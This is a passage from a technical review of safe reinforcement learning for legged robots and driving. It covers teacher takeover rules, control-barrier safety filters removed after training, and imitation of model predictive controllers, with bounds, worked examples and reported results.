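The factor 1 − β appears because the mixture differs from the teacher only when the student is acting. The student acts only in states where its action probabilities pass the rule's check for similarity to the teacher's, and the square root converts that check into a limit on how much the probabilities differ. A different action changes both the immediate reward and the states that follow, so the effect builds up over time and the bound divides by (1 − γ)². Because the two policies must stay similar, the mixture cannot do much worse or much better than the teacher.

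The entropy term seems to have the wrong sign, because working out the divergence gives −H − ε under the square root. Xue and colleagues conclude that a more random teacher allows a larger gap in returns, but the corrected sign would reverse that conclusion.

The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the returns of two policies can differ by at most 100 · R_max, so the bound is informative only when (1 − β) times the square root is below about 0.007. The overtaking example and the experiments are therefore better evidence for a cap than the theorem.

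The theorem also limits the mixture's return, not the student's. An off-policy student can combine the best parts of many attempts and outperform the policy that collected them. But it cannot reliably learn to overtake from data in which no car overtakes.

### Taking over when the outcome would be worse

Xue and colleagues' own method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), lets the student disagree as long as the disagreement is not too costly. The teacher takes over if

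V_t(s) − E[ Q_t(s, a) ] > ε, with a drawn from π_s

V_t and Q_t are the teacher's value functions, so Q_t(s, a) is the expected return if the student takes action a in state s and the teacher acts from then on. If V_t is 50 and Q_t for pulling out to overtake is 49.5, the loss is 0.5, which is below a threshold of 1.2, so the student can go ahead. If Q_t is 45, the loss is 5 and the teacher takes over.

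This rule gives a lower bound on the mixture's return, with no upper bound:

J(π_b) ≥ J(π_t) − (1 − β) · ε / (1 − γ)

The proof adds up the expected gain or loss at each step, measured by the teacher's values. A step by the teacher contributes zero on average, and a step by the student loses at most ε. With discounting, these losses total at most ε/(1 − γ), even over infinitely many steps. The rule does not limit the gains. Strictly, β here should be the plain discounted share of steps taken by the teacher, because the argument does not depend on the size of the disagreement.

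Xue and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.2, and they choose their thresholds to keep takeovers below 5% of steps. With β = 0.05, the mixture could fall short of the teacher by:

0.95 × 1.2 / 0.01 = 114

That shortfall may be large or small, depending on the reward scale. A teacher that earns 1 per step has a return of 100, so the guarantee would allow the student's return to fall as low as −14. Reducing ε to 0.1 would shrink the permitted shortfall to 9.5, but the teacher would then block many more of the student's experiments.

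The rule still depends on the teacher's ability, because Q_t is calculated as if the teacher acts after the student's next step. Suppose a quadruped's teacher can only trot, and the student tries to switch to a bounding gait. Halfway through the switch, the robot may be in a posture from which the teacher would fall. Q_t is then low and the teacher takes over, even if the student could have completed the switch. A more capable teacher can recover from more half-finished manoeuvres, so it can permit more of them.

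### How the student learns from shared control

To estimate the teacher's values, Xue and colleagues first run it alone for 50,000 steps, adding random noise to its actions so that it visits more states. They use this data to train ten neural networks that each estimate Q_t. During the student's training, the teacher takes over if the average estimated loss exceeds 1.2. It also takes over if the variance of the ten estimates exceeds 2.5, which suggests that the student has reached an unfamiliar state.

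The student learns with SAC, and the replay buffer stores whichever action was carried out. Each takeover subtracts 1 from the previous step's reward. This keeps the data accurate while signaling that something went wrong. However, a takeover in TS2C happens because the student is about to take a bad action in the current state, and the penalty goes to its previous action, which may have been sensible. The buffer never records the bad action the student proposed.

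Xue and colleagues want few takeovers because the student otherwise practises in situations that it would not reach by itself. They show that the difference between the states visited by the mixture and those visited by the student is at most:

β · γ / (1 − γ) · (average difference between the teacher's and student's action probabilities)

This is zero when the teacher never acts. It applies to good teachers too, because a student that an expert constantly rescues gets little practice in the states its own mistakes would lead to.

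### Driving and locomotion results

Most of the experiments use MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 100 road scenes for training and 50 others for testing. The car earns reward for speed and distance, plus 20 for reaching its destination. Crashing or leaving the lane adds 1 to a separate safety cost. Xue and colleagues saved a PPO policy at three stages of training to get teachers with high, medium and low performance.

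Xue and colleagues compared TS2C with two other ways of deciding when the teacher should take over. In Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), the teacher takes over when the student's action is unlikely under the teacher's policy. In Importance Advising, it takes over when its value estimates differ widely between possible actions. They plot the results as curves averaged over four training runs but don't list the numbers.

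| | Driving | MuJoCo control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | MetaDrive | Pendulum, Hopper (one leg), Walker (two legs) |
| Return | TS2C levelled off within 200,000 steps with all three teachers; the medium and low teachers held back EGPO and Importance Advising | TS2C beat SAC on all three tasks; EGPO was best on Pendulum but struggled on Hopper and Walker |
| Safety cost during training | Lower than EGPO, Importance Advising, SAC and PPO | Not reported |

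The driving results support the claim that a student can outperform a poor teacher. The clearest evidence is that a version of TS2C that differed only in using the action-based takeover rule performed poorly. This suggests that the takeover rule itself accounts for much of the difference in performance.

The Hopper and Walker results suggest that the advantage in return extends to simple legged models, but they do not show whether the student fell less often during training. Pendulum is an exception. It has only one control, and Xue and colleagues suggest that the best action was already close to the teacher's, so staying near the teacher did little harm.

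EGPO also performed poorly in driving when the teacher was a SAC policy. The SAC teacher's actions were less random than the PPO teacher's, so more of the student's actions were unlikely under its policy and it took over more often. A teacher's randomness has little to do with how dangerous the student's action is, which is another reason to prefer the value-based rule.

### When the value estimate is wrong

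TS2C's lower bound assumes that the teacher's values are correct, but in practice the networks only estimate them. If the estimated loss can be too low by as much as u, the student can take actions that really lose ε + u. The permitted shortfall becomes:

(1 − β) · (ε + u) / (1 − γ)

With the settings above and u = 1, it rises from 114 to 209. A one-unit error in the estimated loss at every step therefore weakens the guarantee by 95 units of return.

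Checking whether the ten networks agree can catch some of these errors, but the networks share a design and training data and differ only in their starting weights. If the teacher never encountered ice during the 50,000 steps, they could all overestimate the value of a fast turn on ice by a similar amount. Xue and colleagues trained the value networks and the student in the same simulator, so they did not test this case. Using several networks did help in their experiments, but changing the variance threshold made little difference.

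Even a perfect estimate would not rule out falls, because it is an average. Suppose a fall counts as a loss of 100 and a student's action has a 1% chance of causing one. The expected loss is 1, which is below the threshold of 1.2, so the teacher doesn't take over. A quadruped that took this risk fifty times a second would fall every two seconds on average.

Xue and colleagues also give a bound for safety costs. It applies when the values include a penalty of η for each unit of cost:

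C(π_b) ≤ C(π_t) + (1 − β) · ε / (η · (1 − γ)) + [ J(π_b) − J(π_t) ] / η

C is the expected discounted cost. The middle term comes from the takeover threshold, and the last term allows the mixture more cost the further its reward exceeds the teacher's. With η = 1, the middle term alone is 114. A car that crashed or left its lane at every step would have a cost of only 100, so the bound would not limit the cost at all. With η = 10, the middle term drops to 11.4.

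The published training rule for the value networks uses only the task reward, not this penalty, so the bound may not cover the system in the experiments. The lower crash costs in MetaDrive are still a real result, but they come from one simulator and do not follow from the theorem.

### Guidance that fades as the student becomes safer

A student can also avoid being limited by its teacher if the teacher gradually withdraws. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex*, train a driving teacher in a simple simulator and use it to guide a student in a more realistic one. Estimated action values determine when the teacher takes over, and a KL constraint draws the student's policy towards the teacher's. Takeovers become less likely during training, until the student explores alone. With any such schedule, the teacher may withdraw before the student is ready.

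Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, link the withdrawal to safety. Their student has to change lanes on a simulated highway, and can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The teacher learned in a simpler environment that rewarded it only for distance covered, so it had never trained for the student's task.

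The safety cost depends on the gap to nearby vehicles:

cost = max( 0, 1 − gap / (1.2 s × speed) )

At 20 m/s, a gap of 24 m or more costs nothing and a gap of 12 m costs 0.5. When the cost exceeds a threshold τ, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. After every 4,000 steps, the threshold changes:

τ ← τ + 0.5 · (target takeover rate − recent takeover rate)

Huang and colleagues tried four targets for the share of steps the teacher controls, and 5% gave the highest reward. With that target, if the teacher has recently controlled 15% of steps, the threshold τ falls by 0.05 and the teacher takes over sooner. If it has controlled 1%, τ rises by 0.02 and the student gets more freedom. A lower threshold causes more takeovers, which lower the threshold again, so a student that starts badly could lose most of its practice time. In the experiments, however, the takeover rate fell quickly.

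The teacher also affects how the critic rates each action. The critic learns towards this target:

r + λ · ln π_t(a|s) + γ · (estimated value of the next state)

λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the safety cost, so it rises while the student breaks its cost limit. The logarithm is never positive, and it is more negative for actions that the teacher would rarely take. With λ = 1, an action that the teacher would choose half the time loses 0.69, and one that it would choose 1% of the time loses 4.6. With λ = 0.1, the losses are only 0.07 and 0.46.

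Nazari and colleagues also use a multiplier to penalize disagreement, but theirs rises when the student strays too far from the teacher. Huang and colleagues' multiplier rises when the student is unsafe, so a student that has found a safe way to outperform its teacher receives little or no penalty for disagreeing. However, the multiplier is the same in every situation, so a high λ penalizes harmless disagreements as well as dangerous ones.

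Finally, Huang and colleagues change how much the student learns from each step the teacher took:

weight = π_s(a|s) / π_t(a|s), kept within fixed limits

If the teacher brakes with probability 0.8 and the student would brake with probability 0.2, the example gets a weight of 0.25. The student's own steps get a weight of 1. This makes training more stable, because the student learns mainly from actions it might take itself. But it also gives little weight to the teacher's most informative examples, such as emergency braking for a student that hardly ever brakes in an emergency. Real-DRL has the opposite priority and reserves a minimum share of each batch for recoveries.

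### What the lane-changing experiments show

Huang and colleagues prove a bound similar to the one for action-based takeover:

|J(π_mix) − J(π_t)| ≤ √2 · (1 − ω) · R_max · √(−ln δ) / (1 − γ)²

Here π_mix is the mixture of teacher and student, ω is a weighted takeover rate like β, and δ is the lowest probability that the student gives to any action. With five actions, δ can be at most 0.2. Even at that value, with γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if ω is above about 0.994, which means the teacher is in control for almost all of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues state that the result guarantees neither steady improvement nor compliance with the safety limit.

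The experiments are more informative. These are the results in medium traffic:

| Policy | Reward | Safety cost | Episodes with a crash | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 16.29 | 1.96 | 75% | 20.26 m/s |
| Teacher alone | 30.37 | 0.25 | 1% | 18.82 m/s |
| Trained student | 47.34 | 0.11 | 1% | 21.80 m/s |
| EGPO | 44.55 | 0.60 | 3% | 20.66 m/s |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, no teacher | 42.54 | 0.68 | 5% | 20.31 m/s |
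| Fixed takeover rule only | 37.30 | 0.75 | 39% | 20.09 m/s |

The trained student drove 16% faster than its teacher and had less than half the safety cost. Its 56% higher reward is less impressive, because the teacher had never trained to reach the target lane.

The last row shows the same system without the adaptive threshold, the teacher's term in the critic or the reweighting. Its student crashed in 39% of test episodes, far more often than the PPO policy that had no teacher, which suggests that takeovers can make a student less safe when these components are missing. Removing only one component raised the crash rate less, to 6% without the adaptive threshold, 5% without the reweighting and 2% without the teacher's term in the critic.

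Huang and colleagues also tested the policies among vehicles that followed trajectories recorded on a real highway, US 101. The student crashed in 9% of these episodes, compared with 1% or 2% in the simulated traffic. The recorded vehicles could not react to the student's car, which may explain some of the increase. The student's advantage over other methods also shrank. A policy that started as a copy of the teacher and then trained on the new task crashed in 10% of episodes, and EGPO crashed in 11%.

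Huang and colleagues tested the method on driving, not on a legged robot. The takeover rule may not transfer well, because it triggers only after a costly step. A car that gets too close to another still has some time to brake, but a quadruped that has lost its footing may already be falling. The bound would not apply directly either, since it assumes a small set of actions and a walking policy usually sets continuous joint targets.

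### When a teacher caps performance

Whether a teacher caps its student's performance depends on how the student is still tied to the teacher at the end of training. Nazari and colleagues' limit is part of the student's objective, so if the best policy lies outside that limit, the student will never reach it, however long it trains. Action-based takeover restricts the training data instead. The objective may reward outperforming the teacher, but the student has no examples of doing so to learn from.

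With a fixed safety region, as in HA-Teacher, the cap on the student's performance depends on where the engineer draws the boundary and much less on how well the teacher walks. A slow teacher reduces overall performance only slightly if it rarely has to act.

Loosening these constraints gives the student room to improve on the teacher but removes some protection. A rule that keeps the robot close to a safe teacher works without predicting which departures are dangerous. TS2C relies on value estimates to make that prediction, so its protection is only as good as those estimates. The constraints are therefore worth removing only where something else can reliably identify danger, such as a physical limit on tilt or a well-tested safety critic.

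Another option is to improve the teacher along with the student. *Hybrid Policy Optimization from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trains a guide policy from a small number of imperfect demonstrations to speed up the student's learning, and updates the guide as the student learns. This suits a teacher meant to help with exploration, but it is harder to justify for a safety teacher, because engineers would have to repeat their tests or proofs each time the teacher changed.

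## Safety filters that are removed after training

A safety filter guides the student less closely than the schemes in the last section do, because it only adjusts the student's proposed actions and provides no gait to match. Engineers usually keep the filter on the robot permanently, but several recent humanoid projects use it only while the student trains in simulation and then remove it, expecting the student to have learned to meet the filter's safety condition without it.

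### Limiting how fast a robot approaches danger

The safety condition usually comes from a control barrier function, h, a number that is positive inside the safety set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a robot near an obstacle, h can be the gap between them. Checking only that h is still positive would be too late, because a fast robot one centimetre from a wall cannot stop. The method therefore limits how much of h the robot may use up in one step:

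h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(present state)

The constant ρ lies between 0 and 1. A function h is a discrete-time control barrier function if every safe state has at least one action that meets this condition. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, cites 2017 work by Agrawal and Sreenath for this version. The discrete-time version suits learned policies because they also act in steps.

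Suppose ρ is 0.8, so the robot may close at most 20% of the gap per step. The robot stands 1.0 m from an obstacle and the student proposes a step of 0.5 m. That would leave a gap of 0.5 m, less than the required 0.8 m, so the filter cuts the step to 0.2 m. The next step can be at most 0.16 m and the one after that 0.128 m. After ten steps the gap is still at least 0.107 m, and it never reaches zero. The safety set is called forward invariant because a robot that starts in it stays in it.

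The filter slows the robot's approach. The robot needs eleven steps to come within 0.1 m of the obstacle, although it could do so in two if it were free to take half-metre steps. With ρ = 0 the robot could step to the edge immediately, and with ρ = 1 it could not get any closer.

### Training with a filter and a matching reward

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combine a filter with a reward term based on the same barrier. At each simulated step the student proposes a velocity, v. The filter uses a continuous-time version of the condition, in which h may shrink no faster than αh per second:

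a · v ≥ −αh

Here a is the gradient of h, which points in the direction that increases h fastest. If the proposal meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise it applies this formula:

v_safe = v + [ (−αh − a · v) / ‖a‖² ] · a

With α = 1 per second, a robot 0.5 m from an obstacle is limited to approaching it at 0.5 m/s. If the student outputs a velocity of 0.8 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. Because the filter is a single formula, the simulator can apply it to thousands of robots in parallel without running an optimisation for each.

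A simulator moves in steps of length Δt, so Yang, Werner and colleagues prove how much safety the continuous-time formula retains:

h after k steps ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k · h at the start − μ/(αΔt)

The first part is the earlier rule with ρ = 1 − αΔt. The second part allows for the error of at most μ per step that comes from treating h as a straight line during each step. This error shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter, but h could still fall slightly below zero with any real step length.

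The theorem assumes that h is smooth and that the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity. In the team's navigation task, h is the gap to the nearest obstacle or wall, so its gradient jumps when a different one becomes nearest. A humanoid also takes time to change speed. The theorem therefore supports the choice of formula but does not guarantee a walking robot's safety.

The added reward is:

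r = min(a · v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

The first term penalises the student by the amount its proposal exceeds the condition's limit. The remaining terms penalise the size of the filter's correction, with a maximum penalty of 1. There is no penalty if the filter accepts the proposal. In the example, the proposal is 0.3 m/s too fast, so the first term is −0.3. With σ = 0.5, the value used in the navigation task, the remaining terms add up to −0.30.

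The filter prevents collisions during training, but it shortens both a 0.5 m step and a 0.9 m step to 0.2 m, so without the reward the student would have little incentive to stop proposing unsafe steps. Training with the reward alone would let the simulated robot collide until the student found safer actions.

Yang, Werner and colleagues run the filter only in simulation because a humanoid has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its surroundings. Limited computing power is a weak reason to remove a filter that consists of one formula, though it applies to filters that solve an optimisation problem at every step. Noise is a better reason. If the robot's sensors place an obstacle 0.8 m away when it is 0.5 m away, the filter in the example will let the robot approach 60% faster than it should. A student trained with noisy observations can learn to leave a margin for such errors.

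### Success with the filter on and off

Yang, Werner and colleagues used a navigation task to test each half separately. A disc-shaped robot has to reach a goal on a flat map without hitting an obstacle or a wall. They trained four students and tested each in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
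| Reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the student that had trained with only the filter did worse than the student that had never had one. Like the Snake agents that trained with a shield, the first student had rarely experienced the consequences of its mistakes.

Nearly all of the safety that remains when the filter is off comes from the reward. The success rate was 91.9% after training with the reward alone and 92.7% after training with both the reward and the filter, a difference of eight layouts in 1,000 that could easily be chance. The filter helped more under random disturbances scaled to 20% of the robot's top speed, where the success rate was 87.6% with the reward alone and 91.7% with both. The filter also made learning faster.

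The 51.4% is a weak baseline because a collision subtracts only 1 point in this task, while a single step towards the goal can add as many as 20 and the barrier reward has a weight of 100. If a collision also ends the attempt, the robot loses later rewards, but a larger collision penalty might still have produced a safer student without any barrier.

The hardware tests ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid with the filter off throughout. One barrier measured the distance to an obstacle. The robot located obstacles with a camera and steered around them even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. Because the camera supplied the obstacle's position, the team could have tested a runtime filter here as well.

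The other barrier measured the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the next stair riser, to stop the robot from stubbing its toe. The G1 could not see the stairs and had to judge them from its joint and body sensors.

| Stairs | Riser height | Tread depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pallets | 0.14 m | 0.30 m | Climbed |
| Rough concrete, outdoors | 0.14 m | 0.33 m | Climbed |
| Smooth concrete, outdoors | 0.15 m | 0.40 m | Climbed |
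| High indoor stairs | 0.30 m | Not given | Climbed; the policy without the barrier changes hit the riser and stumbled |

The paper reports no success rates for these demonstrations. The stair policy also had a modified reward for lifting its feet and a penalty on forces at the swinging foot. If the comparison policy lacked these as well as the barrier, the barrier may not be the only reason the stair policy could climb the high stairs. The paper lists the barrier rewards for the humanoid but doesn't explain how the filter turns a corrected trunk velocity into joint targets, so the navigation task is the only clear test of the filter itself.

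### A student can learn only the limits it can sense

Yang, Li and Ames (2026), in *PAC-MAN*, trained a simulated G1 to dodge balls, which makes the student's view of the danger easy to vary. A throw counts as a success if the ball touches no part of the body and the robot stays up. Their stronger barrier calculates how each joint should move to keep the most threatened part of the body clear of the ball. These are the results when the robot walked back to its starting place between throws:

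| What the student knows about the ball | No barrier | Barrier in training, filter off | Barrier in training, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position and velocity | 96% | 95% | 98% |
| Depth images from a camera that follows the ball | 92% | 90% | 95% |
| Depth images from a fixed head camera | 86% | 76% | 90% |

Removing the filter lowers performance by three percentage points when the student has exact information, and by 14 when it uses the fixed camera. With the camera, the student also does worse than one trained without a barrier. Yang, Li and Ames suggest that the student learns poor evasions when the reward depends on distances it cannot perceive accurately. The filter doesn't have this problem because the simulator gives it the ball's exact position, whatever the student can see. The real robot therefore cannot match the 90% result unless it can track the ball much more accurately.

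A gentler barrier worked better with the fixed camera. It penalises the student when the ball approaches any part of the body too quickly, but never corrects its actions. That student dodged 89% of throws. On a real G1, it dodged 19 of 20 balls thrown by hand from the front, though with so few throws the true success rate could be as low as about 75%.

### Which action gets the credit

The earlier lunge example did not settle which action should get the credit when a filter changes the student's proposal. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare two answers in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

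A training algorithm can treat the safety filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. Suppose the student proposes a 0.5 m step and the filter shortens it to 0.2 m. If the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm attributes the outcome to the original proposal, so the student learns that proposing a 0.5 m step leads to whatever happens after a 0.2 m step. If the filter is the last layer of the policy, the critic evaluates the 0.2 m step, and the algorithm backpropagates through the filter to work out how the proposal should change.

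Both methods have a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. At 1.0 m from the obstacle, the filter changes proposals of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 m to 0.2 m, so all three earn the same reward. If the algorithm credits the proposals, an accurate critic rates them equally, and its ratings don't steer the student toward the smallest. If the algorithm computes the gradient through the filter, changing the proposal from 0.50 to 0.49 m does not change the output, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

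A penalty on the squared correction gives the three proposals different rewards. Before weighting, the penalties are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.49, so the student can improve by proposing less. The exponential part of the CBF-RL reward has a similar effect, but it levels off for very large corrections. The other part keeps growing with the violation.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. For algorithms that sample random actions and use a critic that rates only states, the updates are also identical. The two approaches differ for TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy. In four simulated tasks, treating the filter as part of the policy often gave worse results, and some training runs failed to converge. Extra penalties fixed these problems, and the best version then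 matched or beat treating the filter as part of the environment, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

Penalties did not help in every task, and they slightly lowered the return of the random-action algorithm in a navigation task where the shortest route runs close to obstacles. Such penalties can keep a student away from the edge of the safety set.

### HULK: optimised on the action the simulator did not execute

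In *HULK*, Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026) use the CBF-RL method to train a G1 robot to carry heavy loads. During training, the simulator executes the filtered joint targets, while PPO updates the policy on the action the policy originally sampled. This suits PPO, an on-policy algorithm that learns from actions the policy itself selected.

The update is consistent only while the filter is present, because the student has learned the value of proposing actions that the filter will correct. Once the filter is removed, a 0.5 m proposal that used to produce a 0.2 m step produces a 0.5 m step. Removal is harmless where the penalties have already trained the student to propose actions that need no correction. An engineer should therefore measure how often the filter still intervenes at the end of training before removing it.

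HULK calls the policy that trains with the filter a teacher, because another network later copies it. In relation to the filter, it is the student. Its barrier uses the capture point, which also determined the Laikago's takeover limits:

capture point = horizontal position of the centre of mass + its horizontal velocity / √(g/z)

Here g is gravitational acceleration and z is the height of the centre of mass. If z is 0.7 m and the robot moves forward at 0.5 m/s, the capture point is 0.13 m ahead of the centre of mass. Dang and colleagues shift this point to account for the load, then measure its distance from the area that the feet cover now or will cover after the next step:

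h = 1 − distance / largest permitted distance

The training filter only partly enforces this. It estimates how the joints move the centre of mass but ignores their effect on its velocity, which also moves the capture point. It also limits each correction to 30% of the policy's commanded joint movement. If the combined movement is 0.2 radians, the filter can change it by at most 0.06 radians, even when safety requires more. Dang and colleagues state that the capped filter and the unfiltered deployed policy "do not inherit the ideal invariance guarantee".

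The barrier still improved the robot's balance in simulation.

| Measure | Without barrier | With barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed error, 10 kg on each arm | 0.242 m/s | 0.210 m/s |
| Sideways speed error, 10 kg on each arm | 0.257 m/s | 0.142 m/s |
| Capture point's furthest distance outside the feet after a push | 0.251 m | 0.162 m |
| Largest push survived from every direction | 110 N | 130 N |
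| Combined speed and turning error, 20 N on each wrist | 0.543 | 0.752 |
| Combined speed and turning error, 40 N on each wrist | 0.839 | 0.948 |

In the last two rows, where forces pulled at the wrists during walking, the policy with the barrier followed its movement commands 38% less accurately at 20 N and 13% less accurately at 40 N. Dang and colleagues suggest that a robot carrying a load may need to move less accurately to keep its balance.

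They evaluated one trained policy of each kind, so some of these differences may come from chance in training. They also tested the barrier's filter and reward only together, so the results do not separate their effects. On the real robot, the copied policy completed 17 of 18 trials at a fixed load for each task, but they did not test a version without the barrier for comparison.

### Keeping the filter and telling the student its limits

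Once a filter is removed, adding a new obstacle requires retraining. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) keep the filter on the robot and adapt the student to it. Their students are two existing policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, which make a humanoid follow a reference motion from a planner, a recording or a human operator.

Attaching a filter to such a policy can make the robot oscillate. If the reference motion reaches through a ball, the filter stops the hand, the tracking error grows, and the policy pushes the hand forward again. The policy also cannot distinguish a ball to the left of the hand's path from one to the right, because its inputs are identical in both cases until the filter first intervenes.

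Mohnot and colleagues' method, CoFiT, gives the student a compact description of the constraint with the smallest barrier value. It contains the value of h, how fast h is changing, and the two parts of the filter's condition written in terms of the student's own action:

(direction) · (action) + (margin) ≥ 0

In the example of the robot 1.0 m from an obstacle, the action is the length of the forward step, the direction is −1 and the margin is 0.2. The student can work out from the direction and margin that the filter will cut any step longer than 0.2 m. The filter has to calculate both numbers anyway, so sharing them adds little computation. Their meaning doesn't depend on the shape of the obstacle.

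The student also receives a short history of constraints and corrections. Its reward penalizes large corrections, proposals that break the condition, and cases where the filter has to relax a constraint because it cannot satisfy all of them at once.

In tests with spherical obstacles, giving the student only the direction or only the margin worked no better than giving it no constraint information, but giving it both greatly reduced violations. Having both even worked better than having complete information about the obstacles' positions. A likely reason is that a student given positions would have to learn how each joint affects each gap.

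Mohnot and colleagues then trained on household scenes where some obstacles blocked the reference motion. They kept the filter on in every test. Violation time is the share of time steps in which the robot broke a clearance limit.

| Policy | Fine-tuning | Violation time | Average filter correction | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST2 | Without the filter | 23.75% | 0.857 rad | 4.08 cm |
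| TWIST2 | With the filter | 19.31% | 0.458 rad | 3.77 cm |
| TWIST2 | Filter and constraint description | 5.01% | 0.251 rad | 3.54 cm |
| TWIST2 | Full CoFiT | 1.71% | 0.188 rad | 4.33 cm |
| SONIC | Without the filter | 20.45% | 1.202 rad | 7.11 cm |
| SONIC | With the filter | 14.20% | 0.517 rad | 12.63 cm |
| SONIC | Filter and constraint description | 12.40% | 0.405 rad | 12.53 cm |
| SONIC | Full CoFiT | 11.27% | 0.369 rad | 13.07 cm |

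For TWIST2, sharing the constraint information cut violation time by 74% and the filter's corrections by 45%, even though the student was not penalized for being corrected. Tracking also became slightly more accurate. SONIC improved less, with violations down 13% and corrections down 22%. In both cases, sharing the information helped more than penalties alone.

The table also shows that a runtime filter does not guarantee safety on a humanoid. Even with full CoFiT, the robot broke a limit 1.7% or 11.3% of the time. The filter relies on an approximate model, acts at intervals and can relax its constraints.

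In a hardware test, a G1 robot had to reach past a basketball. With TWIST2, CoFiT reduced violation time from 46.9% to 8.1%. Operators had to stop the robot because it thrashed in five of ten trials with the comparison policy, and in none with CoFiT. With SONIC, violation time fell from 7.6% to 5.2% and operators never had to stop the robot, but tracking error rose from 5.5 to 12.2 cm. The comparison policies had trained without the filter, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the shared constraint information.

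### What each choice costs

Removing the filter makes the student less reliable. In the navigation task, failures rose from 1.0% to 7.3% even for the student that had trained with both the filter and the reward. In dodgeball, reliability fell by 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on what the student could sense.

Removing the filter does not necessarily make the robot faster. The CBF-RL reward penalises any approach faster than the barrier allows, so a well-trained student will still slow down near obstacles without the filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues report success rates for the navigation task but not travel times, which would show how much this slows the robot.

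Keeping the filter after training requires more sensing and computation. The filter needs an accurate position for every obstacle. Mohnot and colleagues got the positions of the ball and the robot's pelvis from a motion-capture system, which is rarely available outside a laboratory. The filter can also reduce tracking accuracy, although part of that loss is unavoidable when the reference motion passes through an obstacle. SONIC's tracking error rose by 78% after fine-tuning with the filter but no penalties. Mohnot and colleagues suspect the error rose because SONIC has no feedback about its position in the room, but they did not test this.

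How much a student needs to learn about a permanent filter seems to depend on the robot. In the navigation task, the student that trained with only the filter succeeded 98.8% of the time with the filter on, so the barrier reward added almost nothing. That robot moves at exactly the velocity the filter selects. A humanoid has to keep its balance while the filter changes its joint commands. A student that has not trained for this can fail badly, as the five emergency stops show.

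None of these projects tested the same student on a real robot with the filter on and off. The simulated results favour keeping the filter when the robot can locate the hazard accurately and the student has trained with it. This does not carry over to blind stair climbing, where the robot cannot see the next riser and so has no measured distance to give the filter.

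## Imitating a model predictive controller without falling

A model predictive controller (MPC) plans the whole movement, whereas a safety filter can only adjust an action the student has proposed. A student can therefore learn to walk by copying an MPC, without reward or trial and error. However, the copy is never exact, and small errors can add up to a fall.

### Planning a quarter of a second ahead

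An MPC searches for the sequence of actions that gives the best predicted motion over a short period called the horizon. The robot carries out only the start of this plan. The controller then measures the robot's state again and makes a new plan.

Youm, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Imitating and Finetuning Model Predictive Control for Robust and Symmetric Quadrupedal Locomotion*, built one for the small Mini Cheetah quadruped. It plans 26 steps of 0.01 seconds and minimises the sum, over those steps, of:

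‖x − x̄‖_Q + ‖u‖_R

Here x is the predicted position, orientation and velocity of the trunk, x̄ is the desired motion, and u contains the forces between the feet and the ground. Q weights the errors between x and x̄, and R weights the forces. Friction constraints limit the sideways force at each foot to a fraction of the vertical force so that the foot does not slip.

*Iteratively Learning Muscle Memory for Legged Robots* (2025) points out that an MPC enforces such constraints explicitly as it plans. This makes it a natural safety teacher, but the constraints protect the robot only to the extent that the model is accurate. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) notes that these controllers depend on accurate models and a contact schedule fixed in advance, which makes them less robust on rough ground with unknown surfaces.

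Model predictive controllers (MPCs) are also slow. Youm and colleagues' solver took 12.4 milliseconds for a 10-millisecond control step, so they could run it only in simulation. In their timing comparison, the MPC took 15.4 milliseconds per decision and a neural network that had learned from it took 1.0.

### How copying errors compound

In behaviour cloning, researchers record the teacher walking and train a network to predict its actions. An MPC usually outputs joint torques, while a student usually outputs target angles. Sajja, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion*, convert one to the other:

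target angle = present angle + (torque + K_d · joint speed) / K_p

K_p and K_d are the stiffness and damping in the joint's control law. If K_p is 17 newton-metres per radian, a torque of 3.4 newton-metres on a stationary joint converts to a target angle 0.2 radians beyond its present angle.

The recordings contain only states that the teacher reached. If the student leans a little further than the teacher ever did, its next action is likely to be less accurate, which may take the robot further still from familiar states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage:

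J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

In this section, J is the total cost over T steps, so lower is better. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the student's action differs from the teacher's in the states the teacher visits. T is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and may raise the cost of every later step.

DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, collects data from the student's own states. In each round, the student or a mixture of student and teacher controls the robot. The teacher then labels every visited state with the action it would have taken, and the student retrains on all the data so far. The bound becomes:

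J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + a constant

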